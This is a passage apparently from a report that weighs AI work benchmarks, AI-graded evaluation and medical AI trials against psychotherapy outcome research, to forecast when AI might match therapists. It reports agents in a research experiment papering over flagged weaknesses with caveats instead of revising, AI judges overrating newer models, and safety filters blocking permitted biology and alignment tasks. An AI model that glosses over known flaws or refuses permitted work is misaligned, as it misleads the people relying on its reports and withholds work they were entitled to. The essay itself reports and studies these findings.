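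In most jobs, someone first has to work out what the task is and gather the material. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models because OpenAI designed its tasks before AI agents were in common use. They add that GDPval is still the general benchmark companies cite most when they announce new models.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, makes the model find the relevant facts itself. Its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, and the facts are spread over thousands of emails, Slack threads, meeting transcripts and data files. In June 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the tasks, no model scored above 50%.

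A model could score 3% and still do most of the work. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each one 70% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the newer model of that name scores 66.1% on a revised version of the test, but that score gives credit for partial success and isn't comparable with the 3%. Neither figure comes with a score for human professionals, who might also miss a detail in an old email.

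Scores for partial success can also hide differences in quality. On the revised test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.8%. But their Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, were 1800 and 1611. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means Opus 5.5 would win about three in four comparisons with Gemini 4 Carbon.

The Decoder also reports that models fail differently as they improve. Weaker models overlook whole files or produce unusable work, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. A therapist combines information in this way when a client mentions in one session that she sleeps badly and in another that her brother has moved in, and the therapist notices that both began in the same week.

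GDPx, which Kan and colleagues released in November 2026, covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, and they wanted tasks that current models would rarely solve. This partly explains the low scores, and 12% is not an estimate of how much of the work in these fields AI can do.

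Safety filters lowered some of the scores by sometimes blocking Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Partly for this reason, the best available model for cybersecurity was Meta's Muse Wonder Full, although Meta's models were well behind overall. A score that includes the filters understates what a model could do without them, but it is the right score for customers, who get the filters too. Similarly, if a therapy product's filter ended every conversation about suicide, tests would not show the model's skill at handling one, but clients would not benefit from that skill either.

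### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests complete freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, a site where clients hire people for remote work, and bought samples of their past projects. They added some work from elsewhere and kept 240 projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

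The AI agent gets the client's brief and the files the professional started with. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues had tried scoring with detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has three evaluators vote on each project and reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. Agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. For example, two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether evaluators agree on which projects succeed, and this matters more now that many projects do.

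When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed six of 240 projects to this standard, or 2.5%. The work was poor in nearly half the failures and incomplete in more than a third. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, but on only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Its final figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%.

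The RLI leaves out the kind of work that therapists do. Scale Labs excluded projects that require direct interaction with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Therapy has both features. Each project's brief also contains enough information to finish the job, because the professional who did the work supplied it. A therapist has no such brief and has to find out what the problem is. A client who says she is always tired, for example, may be depressed, frightened of her partner or anaemic. The RLI doesn't test the ability to find out which, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an AI has it.

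### Extrapolating from two scores

The scores of 2.5% and 16.1% can be used to forecast when AI will complete half the projects. One common method uses the odds of success, because a percentage can't grow past 100 but odds can grow without limit. A score of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, and 16.1% means odds of about 1 to 5.2, so the odds grew 7.5-fold in eight months. They would have to grow another 5.2-fold to become even. If they keep growing at the same rate, which is a straight line on a log-odds scale, that will take 8 × log 5.2 ÷ log 7.5, or about six and a half months. The forecast is therefore that AI will reach 50% in early 2027.

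The trouble is that two points fit any simple pattern of growth. The table extends three of them from the same two scores.

| What stays constant each month | Time from July 2026 to reach 50% | Predicted score in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 20 months | 23% |
| Factor by which the odds grow | 6 to 7 months | 34% |
| Factor by which the score grows | 5 months | 41% |

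The November results show how little the two scores had narrowed the range of predictions. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Its score of 41.3% is almost exactly what the last row predicts, while the best of the other models in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, close to the first row's prediction. The last row can't stay right for long, because it passes 100% by March 2027. Hinchcliffe also warns against projecting the score's past doubling time to 2030.

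The starting point was also uncertain. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of freelance work, six successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 5%. Across that range alone, the log-odds forecast for reaching 50% varies from about five to about eleven months after July.

The test conditions also changed between the two measurements. In 2025 each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents could operate more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each draft so that the first could revise it. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% was therefore due to better tools and bigger budgets. Employers can use those too, so the gain is real, but developers can't repeat the gain from adding a critic.

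### When AI judges the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. The center adjusted the agent until it passed about 3% of projects by four older systems, close to the 3.3% that people had passed. But the agent then overrated two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively.

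The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because checking this work requires the same skills as doing it. One project called for pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current agents do badly.

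The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human scores did (rank correlation 0.90). AI judges can therefore help developers see which version is better, but not whether it meets a professional standard. According to the same report, GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Even a small amount of disagreement can inflate a score, however, if the errors all favour the AI.

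Researchers who use an LLM to rate therapy sessions could run into the same problem. Even if the LLM's ratings agree with those of human experts on sessions with clumsy older chatbots, they may not agree on sessions with newer ones. A newer chatbot may write warm, fluent replies that miss what the client needs, and the LLM may be worse at spotting that than at spotting clumsiness. Researchers would have to compare the LLM's ratings with those of human experts again for each new generation of chatbots.

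### Delegated tasks and whole research projects

AI companies also measure how well agents do work delegated by the companies' own staff. By October 2026, agents at OpenAI were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 35% for launching that training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Across broader categories, the rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

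These tasks are real work, but they aren't a random sample of it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Such changes could also hide improvement. If researchers learn that an agent writes simple code well, they may give it harder code, and its success rate could stay flat while it improves.

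Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by choosing tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holding models to the standard it expects of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An employer may save little time with such a model, because someone has to find and redo the missing third. Epoch AI then tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability, and neither met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

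Agents do worse still when they have to carry out a whole research project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two then-unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

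The experimenters spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half their budget unspent. When their own AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, they added caveats to the paper instead of changing course. Therapists face a similar choice when a treatment isn't working, and noting the problem in the client's file without changing the treatment doesn't help the client.

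Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the reasons for failure appear in the logs, so they don't depend only on the reviewers' opinion. These reasons also help explain how agents can do well at many delegated tasks and still fail at a whole project. A researcher who delegates a task has already decided that it is worth doing, and will notice if the result makes no sense.

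### Easy questions, every time

A person who depends on someone's work also needs it to be good every time. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. Each of the 18 models tested got a score for single answers and a score for being right consistently across repeated attempts and all four versions.

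The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency, these models passed an average of 85.8% of the groups, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. They could get every group right at least some of the time, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of groups a model sometimes got right and the share it always got right ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

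Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so models probably do better on everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A text-based therapy chatbot would avoid most of those errors, though one that watches a client's face on video would not. However, each exam question stands alone, while a client's well-being depends on a conversation in which one bad reply can affect everything that follows.

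### Whether test scores foretold the order

In October 2025, models nearly matched professionals on well-specified assignments but could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. Thirteen months later, they could complete 41.3%. In this case, success on narrower tasks was an early sign of progress on whole projects, which followed more than a year later.

Narrow scores also predicted fairly well which model would do best on the RLI. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the RLI and on nearly every other test in Anthropic's comparison. But narrow scores were a poor guide to how much better it would do. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions, rose from 65.6% to 74.2%, while the RLI score more than doubled, from 17.9% to 41.3%.

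Test scores were less useful for predicting which kinds of work AI would master first. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam in 2023, yet more than three years later almost every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx. At OpenAI, agents succeeded least often at writing a certain kind of code, although coding is among AI's highest-scoring subjects on tests. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the legal tasks and the code that researchers chose to delegate may have been harder than the other tasks.

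Task length was no better at predicting success. Time horizons are based on the assumption that work is harder for AI if it takes people longer, but on the RLI the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

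The type of product seems to have mattered more. Agents' first successes on the RLI were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and data retrieval, which a model can produce without operating specialised software. By that standard, AI should succeed at therapy early, since a session consists mostly of words. But none of these tests requires an agent to keep a client for months, so we can't tell from them how much that part of the job would delay success.

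## What happened when medical AI moved from tests to patients

A version of this question came up in medicine long before LLMs. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula using the same facts. The studies covered questions such as who would do well in training, break parole or recover from a serious mental illness. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

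Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were in only 6% to 16%. Experience didn't help the clinicians much, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

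Formulas predict better than clinicians largely because they are consistent. A clinician who sees the same file on two days may make different predictions, and few clinicians find out how their old predictions turned out. Meehl accepted that a clinician should sometimes overrule the formula. For example, if a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg, the clinician should ignore it. But clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

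Clinicians still kept their jobs, partly because many disliked deferring to a formula, and Meehl went on treating psychotherapy patients. But even enthusiastic clinicians could have handed over only a small part of their work. Someone had to decide which outcome to predict, collect the facts (often by interviewing the patient) and act on the result. If a formula gave a client a 70% chance of dropping out of therapy, someone still had to try to persuade her to stay. LLMs differ from Meehl's formulas because they can also conduct the interview and talk to the client about staying.

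### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did.

Hinton was nearly right about AI's ability to read some kinds of scan. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) reported that Google's system outperformed six radiologists who read the same 500 mammograms. Lång et al. (2023) then tested AI in actual screening, in a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected 244 cancers, compared with 203 under the usual system of two radiologists per scan, and did 44% fewer readings.

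Yet demand for radiologists grew. In 2025 American training programmes offered about 1,200 places in diagnostic radiology, a record, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that his 2016 remark had been too broad and that he had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought he had been right about the direction and wrong only about the timing.

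The forecast failed mainly because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists and found that they spent about 36% of their working time reading images. They spent the rest on other tasks, such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and carrying out procedures. If AI halved the reading time, each radiologist would save 18% of the week, but a 22% rise in the number of scans would use up that time. The claim about AI's ability was also too broad, because most systems detect only a few findings in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop at a hospital with different machines or patients. Adoption was also slow, because hospitals had to buy the systems and settle who was liable for mistakes.

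This should reassure therapists only to a limited extent. Talking with clients is a larger share of a therapist's job than reading images is of a radiologist's, and people can use a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to buy one.

### Where members of the public lost the answer

Health authorities have considered chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The Oxford researcher Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, their usual sources, as Adlam explains in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*.

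When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so about 34% of the time. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the 61-point gap into three parts. The last column of the table subtracts each loss in turn.

| Change from the test | Points lost | Accuracy left |
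|---|---|---|
| None: the model gets the doctors' text and answers once | 0 | 95% |
| People describe the problem in their own words | 12 | 83% |
| The model and the person have a conversation | 19 | 64% |
| The person, not the model, gives the final answer | 30 | 34% |

People often left out important details, and the models didn't recover them by asking. The largest loss came after the model had reached a right answer. On these figures, it did so in about 64% of conversations, but in nearly half of those the person still gave a wrong answer. For example, a chatbot may mention four possible conditions and leave the user to guess which to take seriously. The exact split probably depends on the order in which the changes are made, so the 30 points are a rough guide.

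*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* reports that participants with an LLM were no better at choosing suitable care than a control group using their usual sources, and were worse at identifying conditions. The models' own knowledge was part of the problem with choosing care, because the models alone picked the right level of care only about 56% of the time.

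The participants were acting out scenarios and none of them was ill, although Raman and colleagues call them patients. Real patients might do better, because they can notice when a pain moves and have more reason to read a long reply carefully, or they might do worse because they are frightened.

All three models date from 2024, and there is only indirect evidence on whether newer ones narrow the gap. Better questioning could recover some of the 31 points lost in the first two steps. In a Dartmouth study, six LLMs, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted replies to real patient messages. NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports that they often sounded more compassionate than the doctors, but recommended too much treatment and tended to go straight to a diagnosis where a doctor would first ask when the pain had started. This suggests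 that models released in 2025 still asked too few questions, though the study doesn't measure what patients would have done with the replies, because they were drafts for a doctor to correct.

The other 30 points may be harder to recover, because even experts can fail to benefit from a good model. *Exploring patient trust* cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned no better with an LLM than with conventional resources, although the LLM did well alone. Whether people use the model's answer matters even more in therapy. A chatbot can correctly identify that avoiding friends is keeping a client depressed, but she improves only if she accepts the idea and acts on it.

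### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

The most impressive recent result in diagnosis comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI described the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and published the study in *Science* in October. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

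*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the hard cases work. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful. A second LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and found eight that might be problematic, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

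MAI-DxO has one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses and another chooses tests. The others argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for errors. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

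But most of the skill came from the underlying models. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, and adding the panel raised this by only about four points, though it also cut the cost by about $3,000 a case. *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* (UA.News) reports that the panel made no significant difference in the emergency cases. This supports extrapolating from general progress, because general-purpose models were already well ahead of generalist physicians on these cases.

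The physicians had a difficult task, since a generalist would normally refer such cases to a specialist or a team, and the comparison included neither. They scored 20% in the 2025 version, where they couldn't look anything up, and 36% in the version where they could. Reference materials probably explain much of the difference, though other details may also have changed between the two versions.

The emergency cases partly address this objection, because they were more ordinary and the AI still led by 33 points. But every patient in them was admitted to hospital, so this sample also leaves out people whom a doctor should reassure and send home. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases include no healthy patients, so they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there. Such false diagnoses could matter a great deal in a family doctor's clinic. If 10 of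 1,000 visitors are seriously ill, a system that catches nine of them and wrongly diagnoses 10% of the rest will raise 108 alarms, of which 99 are false.

The simulation also removes the difficulty that Bean's participants struggled with, because the gatekeeper has the whole file and answers in clinical language. When asked about hand sanitizer, it gives the full answer, while a real patient might be confused or ashamed. The 83% and the 34% are therefore compatible. The 83% measures how well an AI investigates when the answers are reliable, and the 34% measures how much of that ability remains when ordinary people have to supply the information and interpret the reply.

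### Real patients in Boston

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. In tests with actors playing patients, it matched primary care physicians at diagnosis and in some respects beat them. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then tried it on real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* and Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026).

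The patients had already booked an urgent care appointment. Up to five days beforehand, each chatted with AMIE by text while a physician watched on a shared screen, ready to step in. AMIE asked about symptoms, summarised the patient's answers so that the patient could correct any mistakes, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician who saw the patient got the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three physicians used each patient's records to determine the final diagnosis.

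For the 98 patients who completed both steps, AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians' without being told which were which, and guessed the source correctly only 59% of the time. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

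AMIE's success with actors therefore carried over to real patients to a fair extent. The study shows that a chatbot designed to ask questions can get useful answers from real people, whereas the models in Bean's study often didn't get the information they needed from participants. But nobody measured whether AMIE's patients could name their condition afterwards, so the study doesn't show that AMIE would avoid the loss at the last step.

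The comparison with clinicians also favored the clinicians in some ways and AMIE in others. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the full medical record, and AMIE could do neither. But many of them had read AMIE's list of diagnoses before forming their own, which would make their diagnoses more similar to AMIE's. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test, so if the clinician had adopted an error from AMIE's list, that error might be counted as correct.

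According to TechTarget, supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they corrected one false statement and added clarifications in five chats. One clinician worried that AMIE's mention of lymphoma had made a patient anxious, Libnanews reports. The study can't show whether patients got healthier, because it had no control group, or what would happen without supervision, because a physician watched every chat.

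The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in that period, and 100 patients completed a chat. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients, and they needed a computer because the study didn't allow phones. The investigators excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them, even in simulations. One patient whose appointment was for something else wanted to discuss a mental health problem and had to leave the study. This happens in therapy too, where people often give one reason for coming and get to the real one later.

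### Better notes, unproven benefits in Kenya

A larger trial, in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, did have a control group. GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during half of nearly 10,000 patient visits. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the tool showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. In one visit, a yellow signal prompted a clinician to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

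Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the AI made better diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no significant difference in treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that didn't go away. The grades were a surrogate measure and may overstate the improvement in care. The tool also pointed out gaps in the notes, so some of the better grades may reflect fuller notes.

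The tool may still have helped patients. Failures were so rare in both groups that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators. Therapy is easier to test in this respect because most depressed clients have a PHQ-9 score that can change. By the rough calculation earlier, a trial of about 780 clients could detect a one-point difference.

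### Checking exam scores against health records

Trials on this scale are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which benchmarks predict performance with patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, which Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025, proposes using hospital records to find out. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs, 60% relied on public benchmarks based on medical exams.

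Alaa and colleagues tried the idea on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. For each question, they searched a large medical centre's records for ten patients whose doctor had written the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, in the treatment plan. They then gave seven models the exam questions and the matched cases. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming they all cover the same matched cases.

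| Model | Exam questions | Real cases | Real cases, if exam answer was right | Real cases, if exam answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | about 39 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | about 26 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | about 40 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | about 19 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | about 11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | about 18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | about 9 |

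Every model did worse on the real cases than on the exam. Across the seven models, exam scores had almost no correlation with scores on the real cases, so the exam didn't help in choosing between them. PMY MedLlama and GPT-4 had the best exam scores, but Llama 3, which came sixth on the exam, did best on the real cases.

Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a model's right answer on the exam barely predicts whether it will get similar real cases right. The last two columns suggest that this is too pessimistic. GPT-4 was about as likely to succeed on the matched cases whether its exam answer was right or wrong, but four of the other models were more than twice as likely to succeed when their exam answer was right. The exam seems to have measured some knowledge that carried over to real cases, even though it ranked the models badly.

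Some of the drop came from the format. The exam is multiple choice, whereas a patient's record lists no possible answers, and all the models did worse when they had more options to choose from. Real notes also contain many more medical details, most of them irrelevant to the decision. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, so its 28% may reflect caution or a poorly suited prompt more than a lack of medical knowledge. All seven models are now old, and a newer one might handle long, untidy notes better.

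The records are an imperfect standard, because the doctor's recorded decision may have been wrong. But the method is cheap compared with a trial, and hospitals wouldn't have to release private data. Each could compare AI models' scores on public benchmarks with their scores on its own records, and publish only how well the two matched.

A mental health service could use the same method for decisions that clinicians write down, such as a diagnosis or a referral. It could also ask a model to predict from early session notes which clients would drop out, the kind of task Meehl's formulas did well. It couldn't test a chatbot's skill at conducting therapy this way, because the client in the record was responding to a human therapist's words.

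## How therapy works and how good human therapists are

Forecasting when AI will match therapists requires knowing how much therapists help their clients and which parts of their work help. If clients recover mainly because of skills that take years to learn, an AI probably needs most of those skills to get the same results. But an AI could match therapists' average results without becoming an expert if most of the benefit comes from simple techniques and regular attention.

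### How much therapy helps

*Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026) concludes from more than 1,000 randomised trials that psychotherapy works for many disorders. *Effectiveness of Psychological Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression in Adults* (2025) reports that it even helps some people whose depression has persisted through at least two earlier treatments, with an effect size of 0.49.

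But most clients don't improve as much as they would like. *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies* (Cuijpers, 2024) reports that 38% of people with panic disorder responded to therapy, meaning their symptoms fell by at least half. The figure was 36% for generalised anxiety, 32% for social anxiety and 24% for borderline personality disorder.

Some people who recover during therapy would have recovered without it. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (2025) cites a trial in rural Pakistan of the Thinking Healthy Programme, a form of CBT for depression around childbirth. In that trial, 77% of the women in the programme recovered, compared with 47% of those who received an improved version of their usual care. So of every 100 women in the programme, roughly 47 would have recovered without it, 30 recovered because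 of it and 23 stayed depressed. Leichsenring, Steinert and colleagues (2022), in *The efficacy of psychotherapies and pharmacotherapies for mental disorders in adults*, warn that trials may overstate therapy's benefits, because researchers tend not to publish disappointing results and often compare therapy with a waiting list.

An AI could therefore match therapists and still fail with many of its clients.

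### Differences between therapists

In 1974 the psychologist David Ricks compared two therapists who had treated disturbed adolescents. Four of one therapist's 15 patients later developed schizophrenia, compared with 11 of the other's 13. The adolescents called the more successful therapist "supershrink". *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) describes this comparison. It proves little by itself because the two groups of patients may have differed from the start.

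The therapist effect is the share of the variance in clients' outcomes that depends on which therapist they saw. Johns and colleagues found that it averaged 5% across 20 studies, ranging from 0.2% to 29%. An earlier review by Baldwin and Imel also found 5% overall, with about 3% in clinical trials and 7% in ordinary practice, where therapists are selected and supervised less closely.

To convert the 5% share of variance into a difference in results, we take its square root, which is 0.22. The clients of a therapist who is better than 84% of colleagues therefore end up 0.22 standard deviations better off than average, or 1.1 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 5. The clients of a therapist who is better than only 16% of colleagues end up 1.1 points worse off than average. The gap between these two therapists is 2.2 points, which is more than the 2-point margin in the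 earlier example of a non-inferiority trial. The same chatbot could match the weaker therapist and fall short of the stronger one, so anyone forecasting parity should specify which therapists they mean.

The average therapist is the natural benchmark for a health service, because a service with a hundred therapists gets roughly their average result. Giving every client the same chatbot would be like hiring one therapist for everybody. The service would gain a lot if the chatbot was as good as the best therapists, but if it was poor, no client could get a better therapist by chance.

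The choice of therapist seems to matter less when the treatment follows a set protocol. In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (2024), therapists accounted for 16% of the variance in clinician-rated depression among clients in psychodynamic therapy, but 2% among those in the more standardised CBT. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites* (2025) put the therapists' share at 1.1% in another trial.

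The therapist also seems to matter more in severe cases and long treatments. Johns and colleagues cite a study by Saxon and others in which the therapist effect was 2% for clients who had two sessions and 40% for those who had 20 or more. Clients who stay that long differ from those who leave early, so the length of treatment may not be the cause of the larger effect. An AI that matches the average therapist in a short course of CBT could still be well behind good therapists in the cases where skill matters most.

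### Technique or relationship

Psychologists disagree about what makes therapy work. In 1936 Saul Rosenzweig suggested that different therapies succeed for the same reasons. This is called the common-factors view, and the psychologist Bruce Wampold is now its best-known defender. According to this view, clients improve because they have a good relationship with the therapist, a believable explanation of their problem and some hope of recovery. Defenders of specific techniques think the content of the therapy matters. They think, for example, that people overcome panic because they learn to stop avoiding what frightens them.

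The best evidence for common factors is that very different therapies get similar results. Cuijpers finds no evidence that CBT beats other therapies for most disorders. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* attributes at most 1% of the variance in outcomes to differences between treatments, compared with 5% to the alliance and 5% to 9% to the therapist. Kim, Wampold and Bolt attributed 8% of the variance to the therapist and none to the specific treatment, according to *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*.

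But equal results don't show that the techniques do nothing. Two antibiotics that work differently can cure the same infection equally often, and that wouldn't mean patients recovered because they liked their doctor. Averages can also hide cases where the technique matters. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) found that therapists who were better at the specific treatment had much better results. The standardised coefficients were 0.79 and 0.59 on two outcome measures, far higher than most studies find. *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (Sanders, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes the claim that all therapies are equally effective as still controversial.

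Norcross and Lambert attribute 30% of the variance in therapy outcomes to the patient, 15% to the relationship, 10% to the method and 7% to the therapist, and leave 35% unexplained, according to *Understanding the role of emotion and expertise in psychotherapy*. These shares are at best a rough guide because they overlap, since a good therapist builds better relationships and applies the method better. The patient accounts for the largest explained share, and an AI can't do much more about that than a therapist can.

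If therapy works mainly through its techniques, an AI system that delivers CBT correctly should provide most of the benefit. If it works mainly through the relationship with the therapist, the benefit depends on whether people can form a helpful relationship with a program.

### What a competence rating predicts

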